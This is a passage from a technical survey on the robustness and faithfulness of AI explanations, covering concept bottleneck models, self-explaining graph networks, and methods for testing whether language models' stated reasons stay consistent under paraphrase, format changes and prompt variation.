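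*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on ordinary image damage. The study tested three bottleneck models (DCBM, Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM) on images with ten kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and dead pixels. At the harshest of five levels of corruption, the top concept changed for 82–91% of ImageNet photographs and 89–100% of CUB bird photographs.

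Many predictions changed too, so those figures alone do not show that the explanations were at fault. But the published averages give a rough lower bound on how often the top concept changed when the prediction was still correct. On ImageNet, Label-free CBM classified 35% of the corrupted images correctly, while only 17% of all images kept their top concept. Even if all of that 17% were classified correctly, at least about half of the correctly classified images must have had a new top concept. The last column of the table gives this bound for each model, assuming that both percentages describe the same images.

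| Model and dataset | Top concept changed | Accuracy, clean → corrupted | Correct answers with a new top concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 91% | 70% → 27% | at least 67% |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 83% | 75% → 35% | at least 51% |
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 82% | 72% → 32% | at least 44% |
| DCBM, CUB | 100% | 76% → 16% | nearly all |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 94% | 75% → 23% | at least 74% |
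| Post-hoc CBM, CUB | 89% | 78% → 29% | at least 62% |

Some of these changes may be legitimate. If fog hides a bird's crest, a faithful explanation should no longer include the crest, even if the model still recognises the bird. When there are thousands of concepts to choose from, as on ImageNet, a switch between two that mean nearly the same thing also counts as a change. Still, the top five concepts changed almost as much as the top one, with fewer than two of the original five remaining on average.

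DCBM also shows how a summary figure can hide the problem. It spreads a total of 1 over 2,048 ImageNet concepts, so each gets a tiny share. When dead pixels appeared in a photograph of a cockatoo, the top concept's share fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The model then rescales each share by its usual variation, about 0.00003, so the top concept's rescaled value fell sharply, from 4.4 to 1.6. The prediction changed to an egret. Monitoring the total or the overall spread of the shares would not have revealed this, because the total is always 1 and the spread barely changed.

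Zhang and colleagues tried to make the models more robust by removing the concepts that shifted most under corruption and retraining the final layer on the rest. This raised accuracy on moderately corrupted images by 0.7–1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.8–9.5 points on CUB, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy. The remaining concepts shift less on average, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether users of the pruned models would see the same top concept more often.

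Other repairs are at a similar stage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a defence that smooths the concept scores, and warns that concepts can be even easier to attack than inputs. In 2026, Uyterlinde and colleagues reported that arranging the concepts in a curved (hyperbolic) space improved robustness to corruption.

### Graph networks that choose their own evidence

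A graph neural network works on things joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A self-explaining version gives each link a score between 0 and 1 and weakens the low-scoring links before making its prediction. The high-scoring links are the explanation, for example the bonds within the group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) test such networks by feeding the explanation back in as the input. If the network has picked out what matters, weakening everything else should make little difference, and the second explanation should match the first. The two explanations differed in all four designs they examined, mostly in links that the benchmark's annotations mark as unimportant, while the important links stayed fairly steady.

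Weakening the neighbouring links directly changes a link's score because the network bases that score partly on the link's surroundings. Tai and colleagues suggest that important links keep their scores because the network has learned to recognise them by their own features. Pressure to keep explanations short can make the scores of important links depend on their surroundings too. This happened at the strongest setting in one experiment, where accuracy also fell from about 95–97% to 81%.

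Their remedy, self-denoising, lowers the score of any link that changes between the two passes:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the first and second scores, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, a link that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 drops to 0.4, while one that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and now ranks above it. The correction adds only 4–6% to the computing time. It brought the explanations closer to the annotated ones in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points. But agreement with annotations is closer to a measure of plausibility than of robustness, and the results for faithfulness were mixed.

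Tai, Zhong and colleagues, in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, instead penalise the difference between the two passes during training. They argue that a faithful explanation should stay the same across both passes. But an explanation that stays the same is not necessarily faithful, since a network that gives every link a score of 1 would also meet this test. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* shows that self-explaining graph networks can predict as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers, and that most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect this. This is possible in principle because the part that selects the links receives the whole graph as input, so it could compute the answer and encode it in its choice of irrelevant links.

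Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that explanations of the same graph also differ between networks trained from different random starting points. They attribute this to weak pressure to keep explanations short, which allows irrelevant links to be included. This would concern a chemist who wants to use the explanations to learn about a molecule, but it does not show that any one network is sensitive to small changes in its input.

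All the tests described so far sample or search for changes, so they cannot rule out a worse case. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces XGNNCert, a method that offers a guarantee. XGNNCert makes many altered versions of a graph, arranged so that changing one link in the original affects at most one version, and takes a majority vote on both the prediction and the explanation. A few changed links can change only a few votes, so the prediction must stay the same and the explanation must keep at least a certain number of its links.

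On one artificial dataset, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five links in the correct explanation would survive any change to about six links, on average, though the other three could still be replaced. Li and colleagues designed XGNNCert mainly for explainers attached to a graph network from outside, so it offers no ready-made guarantee for networks that explain themselves.

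## How can robustness be measured when inputs and explanations are text?

The scores described so far compare inputs, and compare explanations, by subtracting one list of numbers from another. Subtraction doesn't work on text, so someone testing a language model needs another way to decide whether a change to the input was small and whether the explanation changed.

### When is a change to a text small?

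The simplest approach is to count the changed words, perhaps allowing only synonyms. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, instead judge a change by its effect on the reasoning. They studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions and write out a chain of thought, or series of reasoning steps. A tester can alter either the question or one of the steps. Their scale of perturbation strength has four levels:

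| Strength | Effect of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the meaning, or doesn't interfere with the reasoning | A question compares a litre of feathers with two litres of nails instead of one; the feathers still weigh less |
| 1 | Might interfere, but removes no support for any answer | The last step gives the same answer letter, but with the wording of another option |
| 2 | Weakens or removes support for the answer without clearly shifting it to another option | A salt solution contains 500 grams of water instead of 1,000, and the new total is not among the options |
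| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another option | A step now has a red giant star gaining hydrogen and heating up, instead of using up its hydrogen and cooling |

A large change in meaning can therefore have a strength of zero. Calling bacon a vegetable is a serious mistake, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about what happens to bacon on a hot stove.

One person rated 96 altered questions and 96 altered chains of thought on this scale. Le and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate them too, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the person's for both kinds of change. They also tested embedding distance, which measures how far apart two texts are after each is converted into a list of numbers. It had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.06 for the reasoning and −0.10 for the questions).

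The comparison was uneven because the judge received the question, the reasoning, the scale and worked examples, while the embedding model received only the two texts. Some of the zero-strength chains were also complete paraphrases, whose embeddings may have been distant because many words had changed. The result shows that a measure of strength needs the context, but it is weaker evidence about what embeddings can do in general.

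The human ratings are less reliable in the middle of the scale. A second person rated 18 changes of each kind. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.86 for questions and 0.65 for reasoning. But for altered reasoning that the first person had rated 1 or 2, kappa was only 0.19.

Le and colleagues used their judge to check test sets that Tutek and colleagues built in 2025 by having a language model insert a mistake into one reasoning step at a time. In every set, more than half of the altered steps were weak, with a strength of 0 or 1. For most of the models that wrote the reasoning, fewer than 10% of the altered steps had a strength of 3. A weak change may not justify a different answer, so these tests can make models that keep their answers look less faithful to their stated reasoning than they are.

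### What the flip rate measures

To take strength into account, Le and colleagues calculate a separate flip rate for each level $s$:

$$FR(s) = \frac{\text{changes of strength } s \text{ after which the model's answer differs}}{\text{all changes of strength } s}$$

They use it to define two kinds of self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's explanation and its behaviour. Responsive self-consistency is $FR(3)$, and higher is better because a strong change should alter the answer. Robust self-consistency is $FR(0)$, and lower is better. Their overall score, $FR(3) - FR(0)$, is positive exactly when stability and responsiveness, measured on answers, add up to more than 100%. Any useful explanation also has to meet this condition.

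Le and colleagues tested four small models, with at most 8 billion parameters each. When the question changed, $FR(0)$ was often above 20%. One model switched to answering that the feathers weigh more than the nails, although the edit had only added more nails. When a reasoning step changed, $FR(0)$ was tiny, but many models also ignored strong changes. Llama-3-8B changed its answer to 84% of science questions after a strong change to the question, but to only 29% after a strong change to one reasoning step. Le and colleagues conclude that models should be compared only under the same type of change.

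Le and colleagues asked a language model to put a mistake into each question, and the zero-strength cases are those in which the judge considered the mistake harmless. The 20% figure is therefore not a rate for ordinary rewording.

The flip rate measures changes in the answer, not in the explanation. Le and colleagues never compare a second explanation with the first. If a lender's system refuses an applicant twice, citing income the first time and age the second, its flip rate is zero and its robust self-consistency is perfect. Their strength scale is useful for testing explanation robustness, but their scores don't measure it.

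The scale also depends on the explanation the model has given. Suppose a lender's model cites income but actually bases its refusal on the postcode. A judge who reads the explanation would give changing the postcode a strength of zero. If that change then flipped the decision, the problem might be that the explanation left out the postcode, rather than that the decision is unstable.

### How often rewording changes the answer

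Earlier research on rewording looked mainly at average scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that 34 models generally scored lower on paraphrased questions but kept much the same ranking. Average scores can miss changes in individual answers, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, therefore followed individual questions. They gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, with random sampling switched off. Each paraphrase had to share less than 80% of its words with the original. A language model then had to classify it as the same question, and a second model had to classify each version as implying the other. People checked about 1,250 pairs and judged 92–98% of them equivalent.

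Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points, but in the worst case, for 47% of the questions, a model was right on some versions and wrong or declined to answer on others. The average can mislead because it hides changes on individual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy on the original wording as it did by majority verdict across all versions, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions.

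Stronger models are less sensitive to paraphrasing, but it can still make them fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer incorrectly. Among questions GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to wrong answers on 6–10%, depending on the dataset, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 15–26%. These rates apply to deliberately difficult wording. The paraphrasing model may also have learned to exploit a judge model's mistakes, because training rewarded any paraphrase the judge accepted as equivalent. However, Yu and colleagues' further analyses suggest that changes in meaning don't explain the failures.

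Paraphrasing an input may reduce accuracy less than typing errors do. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing lowered the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 percentage points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. Changes such as typos and extra spaces lowered it by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5. A lender should therefore test its system with errors such as badly spaced postcodes as well as with paraphrases.

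Some of the variation would occur without any change to the input. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 government actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs of the same prompt on the same day differed by 0.27–0.55 points on average. From one day to the next, when the actions appeared in a new order, the difference was only 0.08–0.20 points larger. Someone who compared only the reordered prompts would have overestimated the effect of order, because most of the difference also occurred when the same prompt was repeated.

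Because answers change so often, a tester should compare explanations only where the answer stayed the same. The tester has to compare the answers themselves, not just whether they are correct, because a model can give two different wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results across versions for 8% of questions in one mathematics dataset and 30% in a factual one. Discarding all of these questions would probably leave the easier ones, where explanations may be steadier.

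### Four ways to compare two explanations

Suppose a lender's system explains a decision with the sentence "Income was a reason for the refusal". After a trivial change to the form, it writes "Income was not a reason for the refusal". A good measure should report a reversal. It should also recognise that "We turned you down partly because you earn too little" means much the same as the original sentence. The main methods treat these cases very differently:

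| Method | Sentence with "not" added | Faithful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.875, since 7 of the 8 different words are shared | 0, since no words are shared |
| Embedding similarity | Usually very high | High, but sometimes lower than for the reversal |
| Contradiction detection | A contradiction, if the detector works | Agreement, if the detector works |
| Matching of cited factors | The same factor, unless the tester also records its role | The same factor |

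Word overlap scores sentences that reverse the original meaning as similar to the original, and faithful rewordings as different. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes this as a known flaw of BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores for translations and summaries. The problem arises because people can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a few words, but may change most of the words when they rephrase it. In the test texts of *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), sentences that reversed an instruction had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful rewordings had about 0.06.

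**Embedding similarity** is meant to look past the wording. It is usually the cosine of the angle between the two texts' lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, but in practice it mostly reflects topic and phrasing. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original, and the ninth gave a tie. One popular model gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96. The models did better across all the sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, scoring the paraphrase higher than the negation in 77% of cases.

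Negation is even harder to detect in longer texts because a single "not" is a smaller part of them. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence about research grants left its similarity to the original at 0.98, while harmlessly inserting "very well" lowered it to 0.96. Explanations are often several sentences long, so one reversed reason could easily go unnoticed.

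Frias reports on a safety check that used such a score to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. It missed all 56 harmful changes in the test, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96. The embeddings did contain some information that distinguishes reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79–90% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, the best threshold depended heavily on the word overlap, so no fixed threshold worked well.

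Researchers still use these scores for explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measures the consistency of explanations with embedding similarity and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, and finds that the two agree closely. This is only mildly reassuring, because both can overlook negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) presents a metric trained to detect it. On a benchmark of altered translations, the metric fell by 0.93 when a sentence was negated. But it also fell by 0.28 for a spelling mistake, not much less than the 0.38 for replacing a word with its opposite.

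A similarity score also needs a baseline. Vasilyev used a search task to test whether the chatbots' short comments on the same government action resemble each other more than comments on different actions. They did, across runs and across chatbots, whether he used word overlap or embeddings. This baseline is sensible, but two comments that give opposite reasons about the same tax cut could still pass because they share a topic.

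A similarity score doesn't show whether an explanation changed in tone or in reasoning. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in medical cases and compared GPT-4.1's explanations, which had an average similarity of about 0.85. When they read pairs that scored around 0.73, they found that some differed only in tone, while others attributed the same diagnosis to a different symptom. A tester would want to count only the second kind of change.

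**Contradiction detection** uses a model trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model should label our pair of sentences as a contradiction, but it can miss the failure in the original loan case. "We refused you because of your income" and "We refused you because of your age" don't contradict each other, since both can be true.

Checking for implication in both directions solves that problem. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) splits each chain of thought into single claims and defines the distance between two claims, $c$ and $c'$, as

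$$d(c, c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\big]$$

where $p(c \Rightarrow c')$ is the estimated probability that $c$ implies $c'$. Two paraphrases imply each other, so their distance is close to 0. Income and age as reasons imply nothing about each other, so their distance is close to 1. If the second letter cites both income and age, it implies the first letter but not the reverse, and the distance is about 0.5. The method matches up the claims in order and adds a penalty for any claim without a partner. It also compares only chains that lead to the most common answer, which is the filter recommended above.

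All this depends on how well the detector works. One that Frias tested ranked faithful and harmful rewrites correctly 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time, little better than chance, on texts from a separate writing session. The second set had only 30 harmful rewrites and 10 faithful ones. A general-purpose language model may do better. In *SMARTER* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judged whether explanations supported their labels, and it agreed almost perfectly with one of the researchers on 150 examples (a kappa of 0.92). But comparing an explanation with a one-word label is easier than comparing two explanations, so testers should check any judge on pairs like the one with "not".

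**Matching cited factors** avoids most of the language problem. The tester lists the factors each explanation names and checks whether the lists match. This catches a switch from income to age and ignores tone and style. But our two sentences both mention income, so the tester has to record whether each one presents income as a reason. Someone must also decide whether "earnings" and "income" are the same factor, unless the system has to choose from a fixed list.

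### Do repeatable reasons match measured influence?

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested lists in which language models ranked the three factors that had most influenced their answers. The models did two invented tasks. In one, they matched a client, described by 18 facts such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated the risk of a chatbot prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or requests for illegal advice.

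One study measured repeat variation as "positional instability", the share of the three positions whose text changes when the same input is repeated. When models could name the factors in their own words, the average was 0.929 for advisors and 0.858 for risk. When they had to choose from a fixed list of names, it fell to 0.235 for advisors and 0.240 for risk.

Much of that drop is probably due to the measurement, because with free wording "financial goals" and "the client's goals" count as different factors. The high figures therefore don't show that the models' reasons changed nearly every time. The remaining instability is better evidence of changing reasons, because rewording can't explain it. But it may still overstate the problem, because the score also counts changes in order. If a model swaps its first two factors, two of the three positions change and the score is 0.67, although the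 factors are the same. A fixed list also prevents the model from citing a factor that isn't on it, such as the postcode, even if that factor decided the case.

Pawar and colleagues then checked whether the cited factors really mattered. A factor's necessity score is the share of trials in which changing it changes the output. Its sufficiency score is the share in which the output stays the same when the model gets that factor without the others:

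$$PN(f) = \frac{\text{trials where changing } f \text{ changes the output}}{\text{valid trials}}, \qquad PS(f) = \frac{\text{trials where keeping only } f \text{ preserves it}}{\text{valid trials}}$$

For the advisor task, the necessity test replaced a fact with a very different one, and the sufficiency test marked the other 17 facts as unknown. For the risk task, the necessity test removed one risky passage, and the sufficiency test removed all the others. The ordinary request and the list of advisors always stayed in place. Each test had three trials.

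The table gives the average rank correlation between the order in which a model cited its three factors and their measured scores. Swapping two neighbouring factors lowers a correlation of 1 to 0.5.

| Model | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
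| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| **Average** | **0.349** | **0.354** | **0.431** | **0.580** |

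All the correlations are positive, so the rankings contain some information, but most are far from 1. A model's explanations can therefore be repeatable but unfaithful, listing the same three factors every time while the model's decisions depend more on others.

Models also left out influential factors. In the advisor task, at least one uncited factor had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited one in 57.6% of responses, and a higher sufficiency score in 58.1%. For risk, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. The advisor figures look worse partly because there were 15 uncited facts, and with three trials per fact, the highest of 15 scores can be high by luck. The three cited facts had an average necessity score of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited facts. The researchers picked those uncited facts after seeing the scores, which favored them in the comparison,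 so the models' choices were fairly good as a group.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors but not rank them. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 3%.

When a prompt contained an attempt to bypass the chatbot's safety rules, the models cited this as a reason for a high risk score more often than any other category, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score. A safety team that relied on the cited reasons might concentrate on the wrong kind of prompt.

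These influence scores, like flip rates, depend on how strongly the tester changes the input. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, replacing the top-cited risky passage changed the risk score 71% of the time when the new passage came from a contrasting category, and 31% of the time when it came from the same risk category. Even a one-point change counts, and the formula doesn't subtract the changes that would occur if the model rated the same prompt again.

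## Do language models' explanations hold steady when they should?

Language models' explanations often change when they should stay the same, but few tests show this clearly. In some tests, the decision could change along with the explanation. In others, the model explained a choice it hadn't made, or nobody checked how much its explanations vary when the input stays the same. Of the studies below, only the one on file formats reports how often the failure in the loan case occurs, where a trivial change alters the model's stated evidence but not its decision.

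### Searching for contradictions

The first tests looked for outright contradictions. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) studied a model that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One network writes an explanation and a second chooses the label from that explanation alone, so the system is explaining its own decision.

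Their search worked backwards from each explanation:

1. A program wrote statements that contradict the explanation, either by deleting a "not" or by recasting the sentence in a pattern typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
2. A network trained to do the task in reverse proposed a new hypothesis that might lead the model to write the contradictory statement.
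3. The original model received the new hypothesis with the old premise, and the program checked whether it wrote exactly that statement.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that he was outside in the snow, the model predicted that the premise implied it and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". When the hypothesis was simply that he was outside, the model predicted a contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

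Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, so they estimated that about 443 pairs were valid, a success rate of 4.51%. The search probably missed many contradictions because it required an exact match in wording. The 4.51% also doesn't measure how often contradictions occur in ordinary use, since the researchers found none when they looked by hand.

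*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on three later models, which also explained their own predictions. Its program could add a "not" as well as remove one, and it used a database of general knowledge to swap words for their opposites or for unrelated nouns. People also rated how well the explanations justified the answers, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task | Examples with a contradiction | Quality rating |
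|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | Premise and hypothesis | 3.13% | 0.80 |
| WT5-base | Premise and hypothesis | 12.88% | 0.76 |
| CAGE | Common-sense questions | 0.42% | 0.43 |
| WT5-base | Common-sense questions | 0.95% | 0.55 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations don't necessarily contradict each other less. The common-sense results support this, but on the other task the higher-rated model had fewer contradictions. Two comparisons are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

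The rise from 4.51% to 12.88% doesn't show that models got worse. When Jang and colleagues ran the older search on WT5-base, it took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19% of examples. Their own search took 40 minutes and found contradictions for 12.88%. Success rates from different searches therefore can't be compared, and a low rate may only mean that the search was weak.

Adding relevant facts to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a kind of motorcycle, lowered the rate of contradictions from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5-base and from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE on the first task.

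### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction between two explanations shows that something is wrong, but both may still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about the same picture. It says there is an animal because there is a dog, then says there is no Husky because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog when answering the first question and missed it when answering the second. Each explanation would then accurately describe how the model reached that answer, and the fault would lie in how it recognizes objects in pictures. Alternatively, the model may have reached both answers sensibly but explained one of them wrongly.

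In the model that Camburu and colleagues tested, the first possibility is more likely than usual, because the network that chose the label had only the explanation as input. If the explanation was that snowboarding is not done outside, the network chose the wrong label because of that sentence. But it may have relied more on the sentence's form than on its content. Explanations for each label tend to follow a few set patterns, so a phrase such as "one cannot" could be enough to predict the label.

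These searches also don't require the decision to stay the same. In the snowboarding example, the label changed along with the explanation. A lender would do the equivalent if it refused one applicant because $40,000 is a low income, then approved a similar applicant because $40,000 is a high one. That would be a serious fault, but a different one from refusing the same person twice for different reasons, which a search for contradictions would miss.

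### Training models to act on their explanations

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to train this kind of inconsistency out of a model. In their example, a model answers that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, then answers that penguins can't. They had GPT-4 write follow-up questions that the first explanation should settle, and had Claude 2 answer them in line with that explanation. They then finetuned Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) on the resulting questions, answers and explanations.

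The consistency score is the share of follow-up questions that the model answers as a reader of its first explanation would expect. Another language model serves as the reader. Llama 2 explained its own answers throughout.

| Follow-up questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Related questions, four datasets used in training | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Related questions, seven other datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% |
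| Reworded questions, the same seven other datasets | 73.7% | 77.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.0% comes from the first row and is relative to the starting score; the absolute gain is 6.6 percentage points. The last row is the closest to a robustness test, because a reworded question should get the same answer. Even after training, the model's answer to a reworded question failed to match its explanation almost a quarter of the time. Training raised consistency on reworded questions from 70.2% to 81.9% in a set of medical research questions, but in a general set consistency fell slightly, from 73.9% to 72.3%.

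The score measures self-consistency, not whether the explanation stays the same. When Llama 2 explained which of two superhero films came out later, it gave the same two release dates before and after training, but the explanation's consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model answered the follow-up questions differently after training.

Training may also reduce accuracy. When Llama 2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% but accuracy fell by 5.4%. A newer method, *Self-CTRL* (2026), has a similar aim but uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. It works with more general self-descriptions. For example, a model that says it refuses requests to promote discrimination should actually refuse them.

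### The same file in four formats

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, come closest to testing the loan failure. They gave AI systems running on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long the same information as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV files. Each system had to decide a case, such as whether a credit card customer would default, and list up to ten pieces of evidence for its own decision.

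The researchers sorted each item of evidence into a category, such as age or symptom, so that differences in wording would not affect the comparison. They then divided the number of categories that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either list. They counted a result below 0.3 as a change in evidence.

The evidence changed in 25.14% of cases. The decision stayed the same in 36.44% of those, so about 9% of all cases had the same decision but substantially different evidence. These rates varied widely between tasks. In a set of questions designed to reveal discrimination, the evidence changed in 35.5% of cases and the decision in only 15.0%, so at least a fifth of all cases in that set had different evidence for the same decision.

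The threshold is lenient, so it would miss smaller changes in the reasons given. If a lender's system cited income and debt for one file format, and age and debt for another, the lists would share one of three categories. That score of 0.33 would count as no change, even though age had replaced income.

Other features of the test could make the explanations look worse than they are. On Le and colleagues' scale, changing the file format should have a strength of zero because it doesn't change the meaning. But these systems have to extract a file's contents before the model sees them, and extraction may go wrong. On medical exam questions, the GPT-4o system was 52 percentage points less accurate with CSV files than with plain text. If part of a question never reached the model, the evidence it cited should have changed.

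Some of the changes may also be differences between runs on the same file, which the evidence score doesn't subtract. Such differences can be large even when decisions are steady. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had language models repeatedly check whether workplace documents followed their instructions. The models' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but for some checks that involved counting, the most common justification appeared in only about 19% of runs. A model can count a different number of words each time and still conclude that the text is within the limit.

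The credit card results also include the opposite problem, where the explanation stays stable but the decision changes. The Claude system's stated evidence never changed enough to cross the threshold, which would be a perfect robustness score, but changing the format altered its decision in 25% of cases. It could have classified the same customer as a likely defaulter in one format and a safe borrower in another, while giving much the same evidence.

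Longer explanations can differ in other ways. In the medical cases of Ghosh and colleagues, changing the patient's pronouns changed the order of the reasoning in some explanations and added or removed a diagnostic step in others.

### The same decision under three prompts

A tester can also keep the case the same and change how the system asks for the explanation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, did this with language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a particular camera. The model gave its decision and, in the same response, scored how much each field, such as the camera's model name or sensor, influenced its own decision.

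They used three prompts. The first simply asked for a decision and an explanation, the second also asked for reasoning steps, and the third included ten worked examples. They compared the resulting rankings of fields with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that, like Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1. These are the averages across ten datasets:

| Prompts compared | ChatGPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude-4.6-Sonnet |
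|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and reasoning steps | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Simple and worked examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning steps and worked examples | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.63 means that two rankings put a pair of fields in the same order about 82% of the time. Claude's average of about 0.35 corresponds to 67%, while chance would give 50%. Changing the prompt could therefore easily change which field appeared most important.

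Some of these changes may be legitimate. The worked examples included explanations, so they showed the model which kinds of fields to score highly. Asking for reasoning steps may change how the model decides. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. Teofili and colleagues don't say that they compared explanations only where the decision stayed the same. Their results show that explanations depend on the prompt, but not how often the explanations changed without a good reason.

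Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They asked the models to score whole fields and individual words, then averaged the word scores within each field. The two rankings of fields should have been similar, but tau was mostly below 0.2. Averaging may explain part of the mismatch, since one decisive word in a long product title would have little effect on the title's average. CERTA, a post-hoc method, did better than the self-explanations, but its two rankings still agreed only modestly.

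Post-hoc methods also identified influential fields more reliably. Deleting the fields that a model ranked highest generally reduced its performance less than deleting the fields that CERTA ranked highest. However, a combined method called Ellmer makes use of the self-explanations. It collects the fields that a model cites most often across the three prompts, then runs post-hoc tests mainly on those. Ellmer was nearly as faithful as the full post-hoc methods and used 10 to 100 times less text from the language model. The fields that recur across prompts are therefore a good starting point for finding the influential ones, even if any single ranking is unreliable.

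### Explaining somebody else's choice

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, tested explanations of shopping recommendations. They gave a language model a customer's history and a recommended product, and asked it to explain the recommendation. Because the model did not choose the product itself, the test measures how steadily a model writes justifications, but not whether it gives steady reasons for its own decisions.

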